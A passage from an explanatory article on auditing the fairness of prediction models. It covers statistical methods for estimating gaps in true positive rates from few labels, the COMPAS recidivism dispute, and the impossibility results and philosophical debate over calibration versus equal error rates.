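Changing the names might not reveal the problem either. The tool may rely on a written test that measures ability well in group 1 but poorly in group 2, perhaps because many people in group 2 took it in a second language. Changing an applicant's name would not change the test score, so the tool would make the same decision.

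*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) gives the same warning about Local Law 144's ratios. The table shows what each test can establish on its own.

| Test | What a clear difference establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | the tool selects one group less often among these applicants | whether the groups differ in qualifications |
| nPMI | the model predicts a label more often with one group than with another | whether the label is correct |
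| Changed name | the name alone affects the output for these prompts | whether the group or something else about the name matters, and whether real use is similar |

Finding the difference between the two groups requires checking applicants' qualifications. Checking the 60 people the tool selected would show that all 30 from group 1 were qualified, but only 15 of the 30 from group 2. Estimating the true positive rates would also require checking at least a sample of the 140 people the tool rejected.

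## Estimating error gaps from few labels and many unlabelled cases

An auditor who can't label every case can label a sample and estimate the error rates from it. Estimating true positive rates often takes a very large sample, because only people for whom the outcome is true count towards them. The model's scores for the unlabelled cases can make up for some of the missing labels, but an auditor who uses them may be relying on the same model they are auditing.

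### Why small samples mislead

Ji and colleagues simulated an audit of two groups, the smaller with 20% of the cases. The base rate was 20% in both groups, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%. An auditor would need about 96,000 labels to have a 95% chance of estimating this 5-point gap to within 1 point. At 2 to 15 minutes per medical image, the labelling would take 3,200 to 24,000 hours.

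The number is so high because only 4% of the cases (20% of 20%) are people in the smaller group whose outcome is positive. A sample of 1,000 would include about 40 of them. If the smaller group has the lower true positive rate, the estimated gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and roughly one audit in six would show a gap in the wrong direction. On real datasets with 50 to 200 labels, many estimates were two or three times the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

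Labelling equal numbers from both groups would reduce the 96,000 to about 53,000. Accepting a margin of 5 points instead of 1 would reduce the 96,000 to about 3,800, but then the margin would be as large as the gap.

### Replacing labels with scores

If a score is a good estimate of the probability that a patient is ill, an auditor can use it in place of the label. Suppose four patients have scores of 90%, 70%, 40% and 20%, and the threshold is 50%. The expected number of ill patients is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.2. The model flags the first two patients, and the expected number of ill patients among them is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The estimated true positive rate is therefore 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%. With thousands of patients, chance differences between the estimate and the actual rate mostly even out.

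The calculation is circular because it assumes that the scores are calibrated within each group, which is part of what the auditor wants to find out. Suppose a clinic's model gives half the patients in each of two groups a score of 60% and the other half a score of 20%, and flags only the first half. The base rate estimated from the scores is 40% in both groups, and the estimated true positive rate is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. But suppose 40% of the low-scoring patients in group B are actually ill. The base rate in B is then 50%, and the model flags only 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% of the ill patients. The true positive rates differ by 15 points, but the gap estimated from the scores is zero.

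### Correcting the average with a few labels

A small labelled sample can reveal how far off the scores are. The simplest way to use it is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced to machine learning. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the same idea back to survey statisticians in the 1970s. For any average, such as a base rate,

estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (label − prediction) for labelled cases

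Suppose doctors at the clinic examine 200 random patients from group B, 100 with each score, and find that 60 of the high-scoring and 40 of the low-scoring patients are ill. The scores predicted 60 and 20. The sample's base rate is therefore 10 points higher than predicted, so the estimated base rate for the whole group rises from 40% to 50%. The estimated share of patients who are both flagged and ill stays at 30%, because the doctors' findings matched the prediction. Dividing 30% by 50% gives the correct true positive rate of 60%.

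The predictions can also come from another source, such as a language model that reads the patients' records. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses this use of language models. As long as the labelled cases are a random sample, the corrected average has no systematic error, however bad the predictions are.

Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise than labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less informative. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), estimating that weight adds some noise, so completely useless predictions still make the estimate slightly less precise. For normally distributed data and 50 labels, the paper's formula implies a variance 2% to 4% higher than with labels alone.

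### Calibrating the scores in each group

Ji and colleagues use the labels to correct the scores themselves. For each group, they fit a curve that converts a score *s* into a corrected probability *p*:

ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *c* + *a* ln *s* − *b* ln (1 − *s*)

If *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, the score stays the same. For group B at the clinic, setting *a* and *b* to 0.45 and *c* to 0.22 changes a score of 20% to 40% and leaves a score of 60% unchanged, which is the correction that group needs.

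A few labels can't determine the curve precisely, so the method draws 800 plausible curves, applies each one to the unlabelled cases and calculates the gap. The spread of the 800 gaps shows the uncertainty. The method also links the groups' curves, so that labels from other groups help estimate the curve for a group with few labels.

The researchers tested this on datasets where they knew every label. They repeatedly hid all but 200 labels and measured how far the estimated gap in true positive rates was from the gap in the full test set. The table gives the average of this error, in percentage points, for a small neural network.

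| What the model predicts | Groups | Labels alone | With calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | men and women | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| Subscribing to a bank deposit | people over and under 40 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| Rearrest within two years | men and women | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Credit risk | men and women | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Calibration helped a great deal in the first three cases. The credit test set had only 334 people, so 200 labels already covered most of it.

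The method's weakness is that the true relationship may not fit any curve of this shape. For a simpler model (naive Bayes) on the income data, the error was 11.7 points with 40 labels and still 11.5 with 200. More labels make the estimate more precise but can't remove an error caused by the curve's shape.

The uncertainty intervals can therefore be too narrow. In Ji and colleagues' tests with 100 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true gap 92% to 99% of the time, which is acceptable. But Gao and Gronsbell simulated a case in which the scores depended on the group and another characteristic as well as the outcome. The intervals then contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% with 1,000. The method also made the model look fairer than it was.

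### Filling in the missing labels by regression

Gao and Gronsbell designed their own method, Infairness, to avoid this problem. Within each group, they fit a regression on the labelled patients that estimates the probability of illness from the score and other recorded information, such as age or insurance. They then use the regression to fill in a probability for every unlabelled patient:

true positive rate = sum of probabilities for flagged patients / sum of probabilities for all patients

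The regression doesn't have to be correct for each patient, but it must include a constant term, the score and whether the model flagged the patient. The constant term makes the regression's predictions add up to the number of ill patients in the labelled sample, and the flag makes them also add up to the number of ill patients among those flagged. These two numbers determine the true positive rate, so the estimate approaches the truth as the random sample grows, even if the regression has the wrong form. The score is needed for other measures, such as the average squared error of the scores.

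At the clinic, a regression with only a constant term would give everyone in group B a 50% chance of illness. Half the patients are flagged, so the estimated true positive rate would be 50%. Adding the flag as a predictor changes the chance of illness to 60% for flagged patients and 40% for the others, which brings the estimated true positive rate to the correct 60%.

Gao and Gronsbell applied the method to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. They had labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. The method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5% compared with using labels alone, and by about half across this audit and one of chest X-rays. A 43.5% reduction makes the margin of error about a quarter smaller, equivalent to having about 1,540 labels instead of 872. The audit still found no statistically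 significant gap.

The method is guaranteed to increase precision only if the regression is correct, but in the simulations it usually did so even when the regression was wrong. With only about 40 labels in the smallest group, its intervals were too narrow, as were those of the other methods, including the one that used only the labelled cases.

### Combining several models

When several models predict the same outcome, their combined scores give more information about a patient than one score does. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) use this extra information in semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), the method described in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*.

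If two models each score every patient, each patient can be plotted as a point, with one model's score on each axis. Ill patients tend to form one cloud and healthy patients another. The method starts with a rough guess about which unlabelled patients are ill, while labelled patients stay in their known cloud. It then alternates between estimating the shape of each cloud and updating each unlabelled patient's probability of belonging to it. Finally, it draws labels at random from these probabilities many times, calculates the measure of interest for each draw, and averages the results.

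With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the average error was about a fifth of the error with labels alone. Estimates of accuracy were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage shrinks quickly as labels are added. In one comparison, it fell from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 1.6 times with 100.

The researchers also estimated performance within demographic groups for models that predict critical outcomes in hospital patients. Compared with using labelled data alone, SSME reduced the estimation error by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. Ji and colleagues' method did nearly as well for race and age, with factors of about 2.4 and 2.2.

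These results have limited relevance to fairness because they average four measures of performance, none of which is the true positive rate, and describe each group's performance rather than the gap between groups. SSME also used the same relationship between scores and labels for every group, so two patients with identical scores from every model get the same probability of illness. At the clinic, if the other models' scores were also the same for both groups, SSME would give both groups the same true positive rate and miss the 15-point gap. An auditor could fit the clouds separately for each group, but this would require more labels.

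| Method | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | a random sample | the margin of error may be larger than the gap |
| Scores alone | calibrated scores in every group | it can hide the gap the auditor is looking for |
| Prediction-powered inference | a random sample | poor predictions save few labels |
| Calibration by group | a random sample and a curve of the right shape | more labels can make it more confident in a wrong answer |
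| Infairness | a random sample and enough labels in each group | intervals can be too narrow in small groups |
| SSME | labelled and unlabelled cases of the same kind, and clouds that match the outcome | it can miss gaps between groups with similar scores |

### Labels that aren't a random sample

Hospitals often label the scans that look worrying, and companies often review the conversations that customers complain about. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested how this kind of selective labelling affects an estimate. In their dataset, people had rated every response they received from a language model, so the true average rating was known. They then sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. The error in the estimated average persisted as the sample grew, while the 95% intervals shrank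 and contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference doesn't fix this, because the prediction errors in the sample aren't typical either.

If the auditor knows each case's chance of being labelled, they can correct the problem by weighting each labelled case by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged patients in group B, and doctors examine 20% of the flagged patients but 5% of the others. They find 120 ill patients among the 200 flagged ones they examine and 20 among the 50 unflagged ones. The unweighted true positive rate is 120 / 140, or 86%. But each flagged patient in the sample represents 5 patients, and each unflagged one represents 20. The weighted rate is (120 × 5) / (120 × 5 + 20 × 20) = 600 / 1,000, which is the correct 60%.

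Uneven sampling is therefore fine if the auditor plans it and records each case's chance of being labelled. Weighting doesn't help if nobody knows those chances, or if an earlier decision, such as refusing a loan, gave some people no chance of being labelled.

### When base rates have changed

An auditor may have plenty of labels from previous years but none for current patients. Bao, Dai and colleagues, in *Estimating Fairness in the Absence of Ground-Truth Labels*, asked how to estimate a deployed model's fairness when the data may have changed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, solved this for one kind of change. In this kind, an illness becomes more or less common in each group, but the group's ill patients still resemble its earlier ill patients, and its healthy patients still resemble its earlier healthy ones.

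The true and false positive rates then stay the same, so the auditor can take them from the old labels. The selection rate changes, because it depends on how many people are ill. The auditor can observe the new selection rate and rearrange the earlier formula for it to find the new base rate:

base rate = (selection rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In group A of the hospital example from the beginning, the model had a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 33%, and it flagged 50% of patients. If it now flags 55%, the base rate has risen from 40% to (0.55 − 0.333) / 0.417 = 52%. An auditor measuring bias amplification could use 52% as an updated reference rate. A 1-point error in the selection rate changes the estimated base rate by 2.4 points.

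The old scores are no longer calibrated, but Asiaee and Aryan give a correction. Let *u* be the new base rate divided by the old one, and *v* the new share of healthy people divided by the old one. Then

new score = *u* × old score / [*u* × old score + *v* × (1 − old score)]

Here *u* is 0.52 / 0.40 = 1.3 and *v* is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8, so a score of 60% becomes 71% and a score of 20% becomes 29%. Without this step, an auditor who used last year's labels to calibrate this year's scores would underestimate how many patients are ill.

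The same mathematics shows that equal selection rates will usually become unequal when base rates change differently across groups. In a simulation, the gap in selection rates grew from nearly zero to over 20 points, while the combined gap in true and false positive rates stayed at about 3 points.

The estimates depend on the assumption that the model's scores for ill patients follow the same distribution as before, and that the same is true for healthy patients. If the hospital starts screening people without symptoms, for example, it will find more early disease, which is harder to see on a scan, and the true positive rate will fall. The experiments provide little evidence of how often the assumption holds, because the researchers simulated or resampled data to make it true. An auditor can partly check it by testing whether the new scores fit a mixture of the old scores for ill and healthy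 patients. If no mixture fits, the assumption is wrong, but a good fit doesn't prove it right. Labelling a few current cases from each group is a better check.

### Asking which of two cases ranks higher

People often find it easier to compare two things than to rate one. In *Comparative Separation*, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) therefore propose asking people, for example, which of two applicants is the better credit risk, and checking whether the model ranks the applicants the same way.

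For a yes/no outcome, a comparison is only informative if the outcome is true for one person and not the other. The model ranks an ill and a healthy patient correctly if it flags the ill one and not the healthy one. For random pairs, this happens with probability

true positive rate in the ill patient's group × (1 − false positive rate in the healthy patient's group)

With two groups, there are four kinds of pair. In the hospital example, where group B has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 14%, the probabilities are as follows.

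| Ill patient | Healthy patient | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.75 × 0.667 = 50% |
| A | B | 0.75 × 0.857 = 64% |
| B | A | 0.50 × 0.667 = 33% |
| B | B | 0.50 × 0.857 = 43% |

Xi and colleagues prove that, if the model is sometimes right about each kind of patient, all four are equal exactly when both error rates are equal across groups. The comparisons alone don't determine the size of the gap. Dividing the second row by the fourth shows that A's true positive rate is 1.5 times B's, but those rates could be 60% and 40% or 75% and 50%.

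With a base rate of 50%, half of all random pairs are ties, so the auditor needs about twice as many comparisons as labels. In one simulation, the auditor had a 78% chance of detecting an unfair model with 1,000 labels and a 73% chance with 2,000 comparisons. Ties are more common when the outcome is rare, making up 68% of pairs at a base rate of 20%.

Comparisons therefore save time only if each takes less than half as long as a label. That seems unlikely for medical scans, since the doctor has to look at two. Xi and colleagues didn't measure how long comparisons take, because their tests on credit and rearrest data used existing outcomes. Comparisons are more promising for outcomes with many levels, such as the quality of an essay, where ties are rare and a precise mark is hard to give. For a future event such as rearrest, a judge's comparison is only an opinion about who is riskier, so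 it can't replace the outcome.

### Choosing a method and a number of labels

With a few dozen labels, calibration by group or SSME can roughly indicate whether a gap is worth investigating, but the auditor shouldn't rely on their intervals. With a hundred or more random labels in each group, Infairness or prediction-powered inference is better, because neither depends on the scores being right. Infairness makes better use of extra information about patients, while prediction-powered inference is simpler to calculate and explain. In either case, the auditor should also report the estimate from labels alone. If the two estimates differ by much more than their margins of error, the sample may not have been random.

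An audit with many small groups can use data from the other groups when estimating each group's rate. Kawano and colleagues move each group's estimate towards the value estimated from the other groups, and move it further when the group has fewer labels. This reduces the average error, but it can hide unfairness. If a small group's true positive rate is estimated at 50% and the other groups' at 70%, giving both figures equal weight produces a reported rate of 60% and halves the gap. The auditor should publish the original estimate as well.

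The number of labels depends mainly on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, using labels alone, the auditor needs about

ill patients per group = 7.85 × [*t*₁(1 − *t*₁) + *t*₂(1 − *t*₂)] / (*t*₁ − *t*₂)²

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the expected true positive rates. For the hospital's rates of 75% and 50%, this gives 55 ill patients per group. With base rates of 40% and 30%, finding them takes about 138 labels in A and 184 in B, or roughly 320 in total. If the rates were 75% and 70%, the total would be about 7,300.

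The better the scores predict the outcome, the fewer labels the auditor needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for estimating averages such as base rates. When there are many more unlabelled cases than labelled ones, the scores reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between predictions and labels. If *R*² is 0.5, the auditor needs half as many. The hospital's model has an *R*² of only 0.17 in group A and 0.14 in B, so it would reduce the number of labels needed to estimate base rates by about a sixth. A model that was right for 90% of both ill and healthy patients in A would reduce it by 63%.

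For true positive rates, filling in the missing labels would reduce the number of scans that need to be read by 30% in group A and 40% in group B, according to Gao and Gronsbell's variance formulas. The total would fall from 320 to about 205, which would take 7 to 51 hours to read.

These calculations use error rates that the auditor doesn't know yet. A sensible first step is to label 50 to 100 random cases in each group, use them to estimate the base rates and how well the scores predict the outcome, and then decide how many more cases to label. The first labels count towards the final sample. If the budget can't cover the total, the auditor should state in advance the smallest gap the audit is likely to detect, so that nobody mistakes a failure to find a gap for evidence that the model is fair.

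## Judging forecasts of events that may or may not happen

Unlike a model that labels images, a forecasting model can misclassify people even when its probabilities are accurate, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose a court's risk tool gives each of 100 defendants with identical records a 20% chance of reoffending, and 20 of them reoffend. The court treats all 100 as low risk, so those 20 count as errors, even though the forecast was accurate and nobody could have told from the records which defendants would reoffend.

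Error rates depend on both how uncertain people's outcomes are and how good the tool is. If outcomes are harder to predict in one group, or high risks are more common in it, the groups' error rates can differ even when the tool is as good as possible for both. Researchers disagree about whether such a difference is unfair.

### The COMPAS result

The dispute began with COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, sold it to American courts, which have used it in decisions about sentencing, parole and release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest.

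| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Flagged (score of 5 or more) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Arrested again | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Northpointe replied that the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers added that people with the same score had about the same rearrest rate whatever their race. Arrest is only a proxy for offending, and nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the two sides could have disagreed even with perfect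 records, because they measured fairness differently.

Wang and Russakovsky measured group-to-task amplification for COMPAS at a range of thresholds. It was close to zero at almost all of them, while the gap in false positive rates was large at every realistic threshold. They conclude that a lack of amplification doesn't show that a risk tool is fair. They add that one could even argue that a tool without amplification must be unfair, because it carries past biases in the arrest records into the future.

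In ProPublica's data, the gap between the groups is 24.0 percentage points in COMPAS's predictions and 12.1 in the arrests. The directional formula halves the difference between these gaps, giving an amplification of 6.0 points. This looks "close to zero" next to the 21.4-point gap in false positive rates partly because that gap isn't halved. At this threshold, the gap COMPAS predicted was twice as large as the one in the records. At a threshold so high that COMPAS flagged nobody, the formula would give −6.0.

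Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an error in the data. ProPublica correctly left out people without a rearrest if it couldn't follow them for two years, but it kept people with a rearrest even if it couldn't follow them that long. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error could not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who were not arrested again. If it affected both groups in the same proportion, correcting it would change amplification only from 6.0 to about 6.3 points. But the share of flagged people who were arrested again would fall to about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants.

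### How a threshold can widen a gap

Wang and Russakovsky say the low amplification is unsurprising because COMPAS's developers designed it to be calibrated by group. But a simple example shows that calibration can't be the whole explanation.

Suppose every defendant has a true risk of either 20% or 60%. Half of group A and a quarter of group B are at 60%. A tool scores each defendant at their true risk and flags those at 60%. The numbers match the hospital example, so the scores are perfectly calibrated, and the false positive rates are 33% in A and 14% in B.

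The average score is 40% in A and 30% in B, the same as the base rates, so amplification calculated from average scores is zero. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that this holds for any score calibrated within groups, because the scores in each group then add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome.

The flags, by contrast, have an amplification of 7.5 points, as in the hospital example. The threshold causes all of this amplification by turning a 60% risk of reoffending into a "yes" and a 20% risk into a "no", so a 40-point difference in risk becomes a 100-point difference.

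The effect can be much larger. Suppose everyone in A has a risk of 40% and everyone in B a risk of 30%. A threshold of 35% flags all of A and none of B, so amplification is ½ × (100 − 10) = 45 points. A threshold of 50% flags nobody, and amplification is −5 points. The scores are perfectly calibrated at both thresholds. COMPAS's low amplification must therefore also depend on how risk is distributed among defendants in Broward County.

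An auditor should calculate amplification for both scores and flags, since the difference shows what the threshold adds. The result for flags matters more if a rule detains everyone above the threshold, and the result for scores matters more if a judge sees the scores and decides. Neither calculation requires the outcomes of current defendants if past base rates still apply. If amplification for average scores is clearly different from zero, the scores are miscalibrated or base rates have changed. A result of zero doesn't prove calibration, because scores that are too high for some people can offset scores that are too low for others.

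### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and the third is the same for people who don't have it. They prove that no score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

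The proof is short. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of people who don't. Because the average calibrated score equals the base rate,

(1 − *b*)*x* + *b* *y* = *b*

For groups A and B in the example, this gives

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4

0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3

If *x* and *y* have to be the same in both groups, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the tool gives 0% to everyone who won't reoffend and 100% to everyone who will. The scores in the example fall well short of this. People who reoffend average 50% in A and 40% in B, while people who don't reoffend average 33% and 26%. Approximate fairness isn't much easier to achieve, because a score can come close to all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

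Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for flags. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome:

false positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the example, the PPV is 60% in both groups. If the tool could raise B's true positive rate from 50% to A's 75% while keeping that PPV, B's false positive rate would be 21%, still well below A's 33%.

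The same arithmetic explains the COMPAS figures. Among all defendants in ProPublica's data, 61% of those flagged were arrested again, as were 31% of the others. If these percentages had applied to both Black and white defendants, the false positive rates would have been 44.5% for Black defendants and 23.1% for white defendants. The actual rates were 44.9% and 23.5%. So the gap ProPublica found is almost exactly what we would expect if the flags were equally informative for both groups but the tool flagged one group much more often.

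The conflict is narrower than people sometimes claim. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration by group is compatible with equal error rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and a tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't in both groups. It flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of whom reoffend, and 32 in the second, 16 of whom reoffend. If the tool gives flagged people a score of 80% in the first group and 50% in the second, gives everyone else 20% and 6% respectively, and uses a threshold of 40%, the scores are calibrated (apart from rounding) and the error rates are equal. But flagged people have an 80% risk of reoffending in the first group and a 50% risk in the second, so PPV is unequal, as Chouldechova's result requires.

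Philosophers have also looked for weaker fairness conditions that can be satisfied together. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal-error requirements, commonly called equalized odds, in nontrivial cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem shows that someone has to choose among the conditions, but they don't recommend one over another. Having to choose raises the question of whether fairness requires all of them.

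### The argument from coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues that most statistical criteria of fairness are not necessary for a prediction to be fair. In its example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes at random into one of two rooms. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. We predict heads for a person's coin if the label is above 50%. The coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

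| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

This method of prediction ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence, so it seems perfectly fair, and no other method would do better. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, including equal error rates, equal PPV and demographic parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups. The violations arise even though the base rates are equal, because Room B has more coins close to 50%, which are harder to predict.

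Hedden shows only that unequal error rates don't by themselves make a prediction unfair. They can still be evidence of unfairness, for example if they reveal that a tool relies on race. Calibration may not be enough for fairness.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply to this example in *People are not coins* that we predict a person's behaviour from data about other people. We can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but we can't release a defendant a thousand times, so we use the average for similar defendants. Viganò and colleagues argue that this may violate a person's right to be treated as an individual. Predictions based on other people may then need to meet extra conditions to be fair, including a limit on how the harm from wrong predictions is distributed across groups. Equal error rates could be one such condition, even if predictions about coins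 don't need to meet it.

One fair example with coins can't show what every kind of prediction requires, but Hedden also considers ordinary predictions, such as reoffending predicted from a person's features, and randomly assigns the people to two rooms. The error rates can again differ by room, though nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. Judging people by the behaviour of others may well be unfair, but if so, it is unfair in both rooms, and equalising the error rates wouldn't remove the unfairness. Unlike a randomly assigned room, race affects where people live, what work they find and how often the police stop them, so a difference in risk between racial groups may itself result from injustice. Hedden accepts this but thinks the unfairness lies in society or in the court's decisions, and would often fix it there.

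### How error rates depend on the mix of risks

Another objection to equal error rates is that a group's error rates depend on who else is in the group. In the example with true risks of 20% and 60%, suppose the police start arresting more people for minor offences and this adds 100 people to group A, each with a 20% risk of reoffending. Eighty of them won't reoffend, and the tool flags none of them. The false positive rate in A falls from 20 out of 60 to 20 out of 140, or 14%, the same as in B. The gap closes even though the tool still wrongly flags the same 20 people and the police have arrested more people from A.

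Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their colleagues center their criticism of equal error rates on this dependence on the mix of risks. As Hedden describes their view, a fair tool treats borderline cases alike, so that the least risky person it flags is equally risky in each group. Error rates also depend on how many people are far from the borderline. According to *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Robert Long also denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair.

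Forcing the rates to be equal can do serious harm. To raise the false positive rate in B to 33%, the tool would have to flag about 17 of the 75 people in B with a risk of 20%, while leaving people in A with the same risk alone. To lower the rate in A to 14%, it would have to stop flagging about 29 of the 50 people in A with a risk of 60%, of whom about 17 would reoffend. If most of their victims also belonged to A, the change could hurt the group it was meant to help. Goel gives this warning in general terms in a talk summary quoted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*.

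### The case for looking at errors anyway

Despite these objections, the errors can still harm people. Suppose a court holds everyone the tool flags for 60 days and releases everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, members of A then spend an average of 20 days in jail and members of B spend 8.6. Chouldechova proves that, in general, the difference between two such averages equals the difference between the heaviest and lightest penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues write that people in the higher-scoring group who won't reoffend "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

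According to Hedden, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag). Hellman treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, on the grounds that a tool should weigh the two kinds of error the same way in every group. For COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. But the ratio has the same weakness as the error rates themselves. In the example with true risks, it is 1.3 in A and 0.3 in B, although the tool uses one threshold for everyone and therefore weighs the two errors the same way in both groups.

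Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes don't have the same statistical prospects. This principle helps to explain the disagreement, because the choice of measure depends on what justifies detaining someone. If detention is justified only when a person would actually reoffend, people who wouldn't reoffend should face the same chance of detention in every group, which means equal false positive rates. If a high risk is enough, people with equal risk should face the same chance, which means a single threshold and accurate scores.

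According to Goel's summary, calibration is generally desirable but does little to guarantee equitable decisions. In the example where everyone in A scores 40% and everyone in B scores 30%, a tool could produce those scores by ignoring everything about people except their group. The scores would be perfectly calibrated even if individual risks ranged from 5% to 90%. A lender could refuse a whole neighbourhood in the same way, by scoring applicants only on where they live.

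A score can also be calibrated by race but not by sex. COMPAS scores corresponded to similar rearrest rates for Black and white defendants, but ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with a high score were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A woman's score can therefore be accurate for her racial group but too high for women.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether fairness requires calibration at all. We don't usually conclude that an ordinary hiring process is unfairly biased just because it isn't calibrated, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hedden also describes a case where calibration conflicts with ignoring group membership. If the coins have no labels, but we know that those in room A have a 10% chance of heads and those in room B have a 30% chance, the only calibrated method is to predict from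 the room. Hedden would keep calibration here, but many people would object if the groups were races instead of rooms.

Separating the forecast from the decision resolves some of the disagreement. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* argues that systematic errors in predictions and unjust allocations of goods are distinct problems with different solutions. A weather forecast can be accurate even if a city allocates its storm shelters unfairly. For a risk tool, calibration tests the forecast, while false positive rates describe who is harmed when people act on it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties tell us much about what happens to people. On that view, an auditor should also study how judges use the scores.

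A gap in false positive rates indicates which group is wrongly flagged more often because of a forecast's uncertainty, but it is poor evidence that the forecast is faulty. An auditor should report the gap together with calibration and the distribution of scores in each group, so readers can see whether it is larger than the groups' different mixes of risk would produce.

### A person's risk depends on what we know

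The example with true risks assumed that everyone has a risk of exactly 20% or 60%. Nobody could check this for a real defendant, because the person either reoffends or doesn't, and we can't tell from either outcome whether the risk was 20% or 60%. We can only observe how often people who are similar in some way reoffend, and we have to decide which similarities count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the statistician Philip Dawid has written at length about how hard it is to say what an individual risk means.

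Mitchell and colleagues point out that the choice of which inputs a model uses can change who looks riskier. Suppose one defendant is 22 with no earlier arrests, and another is 45 with four. A model that uses only age might put the younger defendant's risk at 50% and the older one's at 25%. A model that uses only earlier arrests might put them at 30% and 60%. Both models can be perfectly calibrated even though they rank the two defendants in opposite orders.

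Additional information can also reverse a fairness result. Suppose the court learns who in group A has a steady job, and this information splits the 50 people at 60% into 25 at 80% and 25 at 40%. Nothing changes for group B, and the threshold stays at 50%.

| | A before | A after | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 8% | 14% |
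| True positive rate | 75% | 50% | 50% |

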